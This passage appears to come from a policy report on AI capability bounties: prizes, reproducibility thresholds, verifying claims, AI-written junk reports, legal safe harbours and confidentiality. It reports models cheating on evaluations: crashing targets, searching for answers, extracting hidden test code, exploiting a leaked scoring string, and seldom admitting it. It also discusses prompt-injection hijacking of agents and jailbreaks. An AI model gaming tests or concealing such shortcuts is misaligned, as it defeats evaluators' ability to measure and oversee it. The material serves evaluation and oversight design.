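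Gersbach and colleagues distinguish contests for the best entry from searches for a particular object. Twitter's bias bounty was mostly a contest, while an evals-based bounty is closer to a search. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can complete a network attack gains nothing from paying the best team if no team beats the evaluator's own result.

Rankings may especially discourage beginners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* describes a study of 61 HackerOne programmes and Facebook's own programme, which found that a small elite produced the most reports and the best ones. A beginner in an ordinary bounty can still earn something by finding a flaw that the elite missed, but would have to beat the elite to earn anything in a contest with three prizes.

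Money doesn't explain every entry, however. OpenAI's feedback contest paid an average of less than $7 per entry, in credits, so anyone who wanted to earn $20 an hour should have spent no more than 20 minutes on one. Many entrants were probably curious about ChatGPT or already had an example to send.

### Agreeing the prize in advance

In Adam Gleave's variant, the hunter and the organiser agree on the topic and the price before the work begins. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities gives the example of a hunter who thinks GPT-4 flatters users more or less depending on their apparent gender.

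Agreeing the price in advance mainly reduces the risk of rejection. Reserving the topic for one hunter also removes the risk that someone else will report the finding first. In the invented example, setting the chance of being first to 100% and the chance of acceptance to 95% would raise the hourly pay for the severe flaw from about $4 to about $6. The search would still have only a 2% chance of success, so the organiser would have to agree a much larger prize or help the hunter work faster.

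Hunters have a reason to propose things they have already found. They could keep a discovery secret, describe it as an idea and wait for an offer. The organiser would then be paying for disclosure, which may be worthwhile, but the prize would not have caused the search. A hunter might also ignore a more serious problem found while looking for the agreed one, since nobody had promised to pay for it. The organiser could address this by agreeing to consider unexpected findings separately.

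The approach also depends on what the organiser considers plausible. A strange idea may need the most investigation, but the organiser could reject it before anyone has gathered evidence. An open threshold avoids this problem because hunters don't need permission to try an idea that sounds foolish.

A grant pays for the search even if the researcher finds nothing. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses grants alongside two other suggestions, limiting a programme to invited bounty hunters and raising the payment with each successive valid report. The company, which sells security reviews, saw little difference between following these suggestions and hiring a consultancy.

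For the severe flaw in the example, a grant of $1,600 would pay for 80 hours at $20 an hour. The organiser would need to fund about 79 searches for each accepted new finding, at a cost of roughly $127,000. That equals the prize that would make the search worthwhile on average, but with grants the organiser bears the risk. Grants may attract people who can't afford to work for nothing, though people have less reason to search hard once they have been promised the money.

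### Failures that happen rarely

A reproducibility rule helps determine which findings are worth reporting. OpenAI requires agent hijackings to work at least 50% of the time, so an attack that works once in 100 attempts has almost no chance of being accepted. If OpenAI tested that attack ten times, the chance of five or more successes would be about one in 40 million.

A failure that occurs in only 1% of attempts can still be dangerous. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of occurring at least once. An attacker may not need to target the same person repeatedly. If the attacker plants text on a web page and 10,000 people's agents read it, the attack would hijack about 100 of those agents.

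The attempts may not be independent. A filter that blocks an attack once may block every repetition, and a company might suspend an attacker's account after the first few attempts. But an attacker can change the wording or open another account, so the true risk could be higher or lower than calculated.

Under a 50% rule, hunters are likely to abandon rare failures or try to make them more reliable. The extra work lowers their hourly pay, and it could make a weak attack much more useful to criminals if the method leaked.

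The rule does save the organiser money. Staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. This could be cheap for a short conversation that software can score automatically, but for an agent that works for hours, at a hypothetical $50 per run, it would cost $15,000. An organiser could accept rarer failures where testing is cheap or where a single failure would cause severe harm, and require a higher minimum failure rate elsewhere. The reward could then depend on the expected damage, including how often the failure occurs and how many people it could affect.

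### How software researchers respond to pay

Records from software bounties suggest that raising payments increases the number of reports by less than the simple formula implies. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) examined more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. By that estimate, a programme that receives four valid reports a month would gain about half a report a month by doubling its bounties.

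Sridhar and Ng conclude that motives other than money largely drive these hunters. Their estimate of the effect of pay is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because they had no data on the severity of the flaws, and a programme that pays more may receive the same number of reports but better ones. They also lacked data on how much software each programme let people test. Even their fullest analysis left about 60% of the variation between reports unexplained. HackerOne, where Ng worked, gave them access to private data but also had an interest in showing that companies with small budgets could benefit from bounties.

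Sridhar and Ng's estimate is close to Google's overall figure of 0.21. Both suggest that raising all rewards brings in few extra reports. Google's Tier 0 result suggests that a targeted increase can do more by moving skilled people to a different problem. HackerOne staff similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to price because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters have other opportunities and respond more.

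Bounty hunters also go where findings are easy to make. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016 and found that discoveries typically peaked soon after launch, then declined. On their fitted curve, a programme would receive about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first.

Rewards rose as flaws became harder to find, but not by enough to keep an individual hunter interested in the same programme. According to the fitted trend, a hunter's expected payoff at the tenth discovery within one programme was about 35% of the payoff at the first. Across all programmes, it rose by about 55% from the first discovery to the tenth, so hunters did better by switching programmes. Maillart and colleagues could not calculate hourly pay or test the full formula because they had no data on how long each search took.

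They also found that each new programme launch was associated with a drop in reports to existing programmes, of about 1.2 a month per programme in their simplest analysis. Sridhar and Ng, with more data and a method meant to separate cause from coincidence, found no significant effect. They suggested that private programmes might have a more stable group of hunters. Both studies found that programmes received fewer reports as they aged, so competition from new programmes alone doesn't explain the decline.

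An evals-based bounty with no end date could lose its hunters in the same way. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major software updates, which give hunters new things to find. A new AI model could have the same effect, particularly if the evaluator publishes new results and thresholds when it opens the model to hunters.

Survey evidence on why people take part in bounties is mixed. Levermore reports that HackerOne users have repeatedly ranked learning new skills above money, and that fewer than 1% of registered accounts have ever earned a cash prize. But in a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hunters, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 14% earned at least 90% of their income from bounties, and another 25% earned at least half. Account holders and survey respondents are different groups, since anyone can register an account, while the survey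 covered people who were finding flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which rewards were among the most important motives.

These motives can conflict with a programme's other rules. Sridhar and Ng report that companies attract many more hunters when they start publishing the flaws that people find. A secret AI bounty may have to pay more to attract people who want a reputation, because they gain much less from a discovery they can't talk about.

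Some hunters may also compare the bounty with what a criminal would pay. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suggested to Sridhar and Ng that this could explain why programmes at financial companies receive fewer reports, since criminals can easily profit from stolen bank accounts. Better security at those companies could also explain the difference. For AI, the risk of a sale to criminals would be greatest for a jailbreak that many of them could use.

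Paying for tools may achieve more than raising prizes. Researchers from MIT and Harvard worked with HackerOne to simulate the market for unknown software flaws. According to eWEEK, they found that ordinary bounties mostly removed easy-to-find flaws, and that paying people to build tools for finding whole classes of flaws had a larger effect. This fits the invented example, where cutting the search to 16 hours does as much as raising the prize to $127,000. AISI's offer to buy scaffolds was similar, although a better scaffold could also help an attacker.

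None of these studies measured people looking for dangerous capabilities in AI models. HackerOne's users can apply their skills to hundreds of companies' software, while a specialist in biological weapons has far fewer bounties to choose from. That specialist may care more about salary, professional reputation and legal risk than about a $50,000 prize they will probably not win. An organiser would learn more by asking such people what would persuade them to take part than by applying an elasticity estimated from software bounties.

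## Checking claims and rejecting false ones

Under any payment rule, a judge has to decide whether each claim is true. The bounty hunter has usually designed and run the attempt and chosen which results to submit. Paying for a false claim wastes the prize and might lead a government to restrict a model for an ability it doesn't have. Rejecting a sound claim could leave a real danger unaddressed.

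### Checking one submission

Suppose a bounty offers $200,000 for completing an attack on a practice network, and its rules require three successes. A hunter submits the prompts, the scaffold and the logs of ten runs. The scoring program marked four of the runs as successful, so the claim appears to meet the requirement.

The judge first checks that the model worked without human help. The scaffold includes a tool that sends the model's questions to an outside address. The replies take about 20 minutes, so a person may be writing them. Even if another AI model is writing them, the judge can't credit the result to the model named in the claim. The judge removes the tool, blocks outside connections and repeats the runs.

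Each repeat has to start with a clean network. The hunter never reset the network, so a password the model stole in the first run was still in a shared folder during later ones. Once the judge rebuilds the network before every run, the model might succeed only once in ten attempts. A near miss could still be bad luck, since a model that succeeds in 40% of runs on average will get fewer than three successes in about 17% of ten-run batches. Requiring nine successes in 30 runs cuts this to about 9% but triples the cost of testing.

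Next, the judge changes the passwords and addresses and moves a weakness to a different machine. The $200,000 tier allows a hunter to study the network, but if these changes stop the attack, the scaffold probably depended on details of one network. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, similarly keeps some tasks private to check whether a model does well only on the public ones.

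The answer may also have been in the model's training data. If somebody posted a solution to the practice network before the developer trained the model, the model could be following a memorised route. One clue would be logs showing that the model used a password it never found on the network. Changing the passwords would expose memorised passwords, but the model could still follow a memorised route, so the judge needs to test it on a network with a different design.

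Finally, the judge checks that the score reflects the intended task. The scoring program looks for a secret string that the model is supposed to steal from the database. Two of the hunter's successful runs earned full marks without accessing the database, because the model found a copy of the string in a file the scoring program had left behind.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions that these problems violate. A model should succeed at the task only if it has the ability in question, and it should get a passing score only if it succeeded. A memorised route breaks the first condition, and the stray copy of the string breaks the second.

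Real tests have similar faults. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on a search for cheating in the centre's old logs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, models passed in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On Cybench, they passed in at least 0.3% of the logs by searching the internet for answers.

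A model can pass some tests by doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding that inactive agents passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so an inactive agent presumably passes whenever the database should stay unchanged. Scoring faults can also hide success. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, they led to a 28% underestimate of performance. A judge should therefore examine failed runs as well as successful ones.

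### Finding the cheating

The judge can't rely on the model to report a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about their behaviour, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

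Somebody therefore has to read the log of what the model did, which can be huge after a long run. CAISI warns that reading every log can take too long and that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, so it has AI models review the logs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that these reviewers get a list of known tricks for each test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, plus an "other" category for new ones. AISI uses a similar monitor but also reviews logs by hand before it publishes results.

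A bounty organiser could copy the arrangement in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), where the agent that does the work can't see the final test data and a separate agent scores the result with standard code. A third agent, which the researchers had checked against human judgement, looks for cheating. The organiser would need to control both the scoring and the cheating check, since the bounty hunter has an interest in passing them.

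### When the scoring rule decides the outcome

Even when a judge detects the cheating, the rules must specify how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which that rate falls to 50%.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

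METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under two other rules. The last column shows how each rule would apply to a hypothetical prize for demonstrating a 24-hour time horizon.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Central estimate | 95% range | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No, though the range includes 24 |
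| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, though the range includes 24 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The hunter would have lost under METR's standard rule and won under either alternative. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A hunter could benefit from this if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

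METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. An organiser therefore shouldn't have based a 24-hour prize on those tasks. Requiring the whole range to lie above 24 hours would be safer, but if the range stayed proportionally as wide as under the standard rule, the central estimate would have to reach about 54 hours.

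The analysis can also change. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A correction that large would have reduced a winning estimate of 28 hours to about 22, too low to win. A prize for completing particular tasks would not depend on a fitted curve, although the judge would still have to decide what counts as cheating.

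METR also thinks prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In a bounty, the hunter writes many of the prompts, and one that tells the model to get the secret string by any means might produce more passing scores and more cheating. For every run, the organiser could add its own statement of what is off limits.

Cheating can itself reveal a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has carried out a kind of attack, even if it isn't the one the prize was for. The judge could reject the claim but still pay a smaller reward for the report if the hunter discloses what happened.

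### Harder judgements in biology

Software can check whether a secret string left a database. A plan for a biological experiment is harder to check, because it can use the right vocabulary, follow a sensible order and still contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. Only someone who knows the subject well would notice the mistake, and for a weapons-related question that person must know dangerous material. Testing the plan by carrying it out could create the danger that the evaluation is meant to prevent. A laboratory could instead test the model's plan for a harmless organism, but success would show general skill and leave some doubt about the dangerous case.

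A fixed answer key is the cheapest way to grade. It treats every entrant alike, and the person applying it doesn't need to be an expert. But it works best for short questions with one right answer, and a model could answer many of these without being able to plan an experiment. Some keys also contain wrong answers, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed, and these errors are harder to notice when there is no second grader to disagree with the key.

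Experts can judge a whole plan and accept a sound method that the question's author didn't think of. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes expert grading as often the most credible method for complicated tasks, but slow and expensive. Experts can also disagree. In *BankerToolBench*, an automated grader matched human grades more consistently than a second person did. An expert could reject an unfamiliar answer that is right, and this problem may grow with time, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are rapidly surpassing expert baselines.

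AI models can grade long answers cheaply. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an example prompt that instructs the grader to pair each step of the tested model's protocol with the most similar step in a prewritten reference answer, then judge whether the two match in content and detail. This needs less biological judgement than grading without a reference answer. But a valid protocol that uses a different method may score badly, and for a weapons question the organiser would have to write down and protect a correct answer.

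Studies of student work give a rough idea of how accurate AI graders are. In a bioinformatics course covered by *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), AI graders generally matched teaching assistants' decisions 80% to 90% of the time. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 answers. A structured rubric raised every model's agreement with human graders, in Gemini's case from 0.829 to 0.888, where 1 is perfect. None of the models fully matched the experts' pattern of grades, particularly at the top, where a judge would decide a prize.

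Even 90% accuracy isn't enough when most claims are false. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are sound and the grader judges 90% of each kind correctly. It would pass four or five sound claims and nine or ten false ones, so about two-thirds of the claims it passed would be wrong. AI graders may also be biased. *Skewed Score* (2025) cites studies in which they favored answers from the same model, or scored machine-written text above human writing.

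For a biology bounty, an organiser could use an AI grader to sort the claims and have at least two experts judge any that might earn money. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to disclose whether they compared an automated grader with human graders and how closely they agreed. An organiser could publish the same information without revealing any dangerous answers.

### The cost of false reports

False reports can overwhelm a bounty programme, as they did for curl, a software tool that transfers data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, ended its programme at the end of January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), the share of reports he could confirm as security flaws had fallen from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Early in 2026 he received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a security flaw, and each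 report now took longer to check.

TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty "gives people too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were worthless AI-written reports. He also complained that people were sending more bad reports, though he suspected AI in many of these.

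After the bounty ended, worthless reports stopped being a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15% to 16%, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all of them used AI. Removing the money may have helped, but AI tools were also improving, and he heard of the same trend from many other open-source projects. Handling the good reports was still a strain. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that he was working more than ever.

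Checking a capability claim could cost far more than checking a report about curl. METR runs each task six times, has several people review suspicious runs, and usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. If checking a claim hypothetically costs $2,000, the organiser spends $40,000 on checking for each sound claim when 5% of claims are sound, and about $13,000 when 15% are.

Bounty platforms have also seen a surge in reports. Bugcrowd reported in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional hackers. It blamed automated pipelines, inexperienced users of AI tools, and security firms that submitted thin reports from several fake accounts and used its staff's verdicts to teach their AI systems which findings were valid.

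It's less clear how far report quality has fallen on the rival platform HackerOne. In April, HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions had grown by 76% in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. But in November, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Help Net Security that submissions had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). That means the valid share had fallen by about a third, though part of the drop may be temporary because more reports were waiting for a decision. Sprague couldn't say how many submissions came from AI, partly because many good reports now involve it.

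Some automated systems find real flaws. HackerOne (2025) credited fully autonomous agents with more than 560 valid reports. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an AI system that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributed its success to verifying each finding with ordinary software rather than relying on a language model's output.

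Without such a check, even a strong system can be wrong. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes Stenberg on an AI scan of curl that followed Anthropic's offer of its latest model to open-source projects. The scan reported five security flaws, of which the curl team confirmed one. Three were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

Organizers of a capability bounty have no reason to ban automated bounty hunters, since a scaffold is just as informative if an AI wrote it. But XBOW's method of checking findings with a program suits network attacks much better than biological plans, because no program can dependably make the final check on a biological plan.

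### Ways to keep false claims out

An entry fee would hurt people who send many bad reports more than those who send a few good ones. In the earlier invented example, one hunter files 12 machine-written reports an hour and earns an average of $30 an hour. A fee of $5 per report would cost that hunter $60 an hour, leaving an average loss of $30. The hunter looking for common flaws files only after finding one, so the fee would cut their pay from $20 an hour to just under $19.

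The $5 fee would exclude people who can't easily pay across borders and those who would have reported a problem for no reward. Refunding it for honest mistakes would help, though the judge would have to decide who was honest. The fee probably wouldn't deter the firms Bugcrowd described, because $5 is a low price for an expert's verdict. A fee that covered the full $2,000 check would leave mostly well-funded companies submitting claims.

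Reputation limits use a hunter's past reports to predict the quality of the next one. The software project Node.js set a minimum score on HackerOne after receiving more than 30 reports in a month over the holidays. Under the rule, announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers without a score could at first submit a limited number of reports, but from 19 February they had to contact the security team through a chat service instead. A similar rule in a biology bounty would shut out a virologist who had never reported a software flaw.

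Treating all submitters alike can also put off skilled researchers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, who couldn't see himself continuing to send his best work to programmes that didn't distinguish him from people without credibility. He also complained about slow reviews. Bugcrowd instead limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have under review at once, so a newcomer with one good finding can still submit it.

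Help Net Security also reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires a working demonstration of each flaw. For a capability bounty, the equivalent would be a complete scaffold, full logs and a set-up that the judge can run. This requirement probably removes more bad claims than any other filter, because it is hard to invent a finding that survives a rerun. But it would exclude someone who noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary use and couldn't afford ten long runs, and it would miss failures too rare to meet a reproducibility rule. In biology, it would require hunters to produce and send hazardous text. The organiser could accept short descriptions first and test the promising ones itself.

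Automated screening burdens hunters less than any other filter. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear duplicates, spam and other simple cases. Lee, who runs the company's operations, claims that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these cases. A novel capability claim is rarely a simple case, and a screener trained on past reports might reject it for looking unusual. If the screener also gives higher scores to machine-written text, it could rank a polished but baseless report above a clumsy report of a real danger.

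### Appeals

Several checks in a row can reject a sound claim even when each is fairly reliable. If a true result has a 95% chance of passing each of the five checks in the network example, and the errors are independent, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all. An organiser that wants to know about real dangers therefore needs a way to correct mistaken rejections.

On HackerOne, a researcher can have a person review an automatically closed report by leaving a comment. Bugcrowd requires anyone it has banned for mass submissions to file a formal appeal and prove their identity. An evals-based bounty could let a hunter appeal to a judge who hadn't seen the claim before, using the saved logs and one new batch of runs. Unlimited reruns would again let a hunter keep trying until the model succeeded by chance.

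Hunters usually need to know why their claim was rejected to appeal, but in biology the explanation can be dangerous. A judge who points out the wrong step in a weapons-related plan helps correct it, and someone could submit repeatedly to collect such corrections, much as the firms on Bugcrowd collected verdicts. The judge could instead tell the hunter only that the answer failed on accuracy, and give the detailed reasons to a second expert who hears the appeal.

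## Confidentiality, legal protection and who may take part

Before testing anything, a hunter who wants a reward usually has to accept the organiser's terms on who may enter and what entrants may publish. Hunters also need to know whether the company that owns the model could ban or sue them for testing it. Someone who fears losing their account or their right to publish may stay away even if the prize is large.

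### Open and vetted entry

Open entry can attract people the organiser wouldn't have thought to invite. Palisade invited nine start-ups to its first hacking competition, but the only start-up that took part was one it hadn't invited. Vetted entry lets the organiser check people's identities and experience before giving them dangerous questions or special access. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore suggests an on-site room where approved testers could examine a model's inner workings without being able to take a copy away.

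But vetting also lets a company choose who scrutinises its models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes, and that applicants without such contacts might never hear back. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

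OpenAI also has a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI commissions the work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This arrangement may suit a company with specific questions, but it gives members little chance to pursue unusual ideas of their own.

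Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, charities or a public body choose the researchers. Each organisation would get its own API keys, so the AI company could trace any misuse back to it. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But an organisation held responsible for misuse might admit only people it already knows, which would bring back the favouritism. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the AI companies could also choose only friendly partners.

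An organiser can let people start before vetting them. In the hypothetical network bounty, anyone could work on the practice network, and the organiser could check identities before giving access to the final network or paying a prize. A biology bounty could begin with an open round on harmless experiments, then invite the best entrants to a confidential round. A virologist with no history of bug hunting could qualify this way.

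### Bans and lawsuits

A bounty participant can send a model the same prompts as someone trying to misuse it, so a company that sees only the prompts has good reason to close both accounts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the terms of service for popular AI systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the testing that reveals safety flaws. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised other people's work.

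Fear of a ban can also change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or test a model's text instead of its images or use of tools. A bounty that offers its largest prizes for dangerous findings could therefore fail to attract researchers to that work if the company's ordinary terms still allow it to ban them for doing it.

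Testers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits over getting round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is hard to say how these laws apply to attacks on AI models. Some violations are also crimes, including wilful violations of Section 1201 for private financial gain, which could particularly worry someone testing a model for a cash prize.

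Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any that it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would depend on what researchers did, so someone who used a flaw to cause harm couldn't claim it.

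The company would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves in their safe harbours for conventional security research. If a bounty contest lasts one week and an appeal takes two, a suspended hunter's account would be reinstated only after the contest had ended, so the organiser would do better to register hunters' accounts with the company beforehand.

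OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though what this covered remained somewhat unclear. An independent bounty hunter might not count as an academic. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

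More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported that some companies supported the idea, but that several had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Klyman and colleagues urged Congress to protect AI researchers by law. They also backed a request for a DMCA exemption, which the Justice Department's computer crime section supported. They warned, however, that an exemption alone would not be enough because researchers could still face claims under other laws.

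Safety testing can itself cause damage, so a safe harbour should require hunters to contain their tests as well as report their findings privately. Even in a professional evaluation, AISI's agents acted on the live internet. Klyman and colleagues also argued that safety testing adds no safety risk, since foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because an adversary's knowledge of a flaw wouldn't undo any damage caused by testing for it.

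### The legal position in 2026

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and tests of its unintended behaviour, even when these wouldn't count as conventional security research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

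The terms deal with some of the weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues identified. HackerOne explains that a company can't decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse to pay for them. The terms mainly cover legal action, so researchers still risk having their accounts suspended.

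A company can give up only its own claims, so its promise not to sue doesn't rule out criminal charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had pushed the department for further guidance. A company's promise also wouldn't stop another business from suing a hunter whose agent attacked its network by mistake.

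Some safe harbours suit capability research poorly even where they apply. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This makes sense for software, where a hunter can prove a flaw by opening a customer database without copying it. Elicitation requires the opposite approach, because a hunter who stops a simulated attack at the fifth milestone hasn't shown that the model could finish it.

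An independent evaluator faces a further difficulty because it can't waive the developer's terms. Levermore advises independent organisers to assess their own legal risk before building a contest around a developer's system. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the organiser could use open-weight models, which hunters can run without an account. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason researchers so often tested Meta's Llama models. But a bounty limited to such models could miss the most capable ones.

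### Which flaws companies accept

Companies also discourage reports by leaving flaws out of scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. About 40% offered bounties, another 24% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

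Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the main results.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting text that changes what a model does) | 10 | 4 |
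| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but the pattern is clear. Companies readily accept AI flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their intellectual property, and are much less willing to accept problems with what a model tells its user. Dangerous capabilities that evaluators missed don't appear as a separate category.

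Of the companies that told hunters why they excluded certain flaws, eight wanted a clearer security impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for an AI model, and five objected that hunters couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to protect users from attackers, but not for biological weapons, where the user may be the attacker.

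About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Based on these figures, only about a fifth of the 264 companies appear to have offered researchers this protection in writing.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on reports of AI flaws, and the coding company Cursor had fixed some. Piao and colleagues couldn't see the terms of private programmes, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty. Still, a hunter deciding whether to spend 80 hours on a search has to rely on the published rules.

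### How confidential bounties can reduce public knowledge

A bounty with a confidentiality agreement can lead people to report startling failures privately to the company instead of posting them online, so the public doesn't learn about them. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities lists this among the most significant downsides of AI bounties. When he wrote it, OpenAI had not released the entries to its ChatGPT contest, some of which people might otherwise have posted.

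The agreement can also silence people who win nothing. If 100 people sign the agreement for OpenAI's biology programme and one wins the prize, the other 99 must still keep quiet, without OpenAI paying them. One of them might have found a method that worked on four questions out of five, which outsiders would probably want to know about.

However, many of these people would never have looked for failures without the bounty. Suppose researchers would have posted four serious failures without a bounty, and a confidential bounty brings in 20. The company can now work on all 20, but the public hears of none. If the company published half of them once it was safe, the public would hear of ten. The confidentiality terms therefore cause the loss of public knowledge, and an organiser could change them and keep the reward.

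Publishing a model's failures can be useful even when it gives the developer nothing to fix. Akash Wasil told Levermore that people's published tests of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had caused very little harm and had led policymakers to invite AI safety researchers to discuss longer-term dangers.

Sydney is a favourable example, however, because a transcript of a chatbot behaving strangely is of little use to a criminal. A prompt that unlocks detailed weapons advice, or a scaffold that lets a model complete a network attack, could be useful to anyone who copied it. Publishing findings like these in full would be reckless, since the developer may need months to respond and nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

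The danger usually lies in the method, which a company can withhold while admitting that somebody succeeded. Levermore wants judges to explain publicly why they consider a submission too dangerous to release. He points to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed examples of dangerous prompts and answers with some details blacked out.

### Publishing part of a finding

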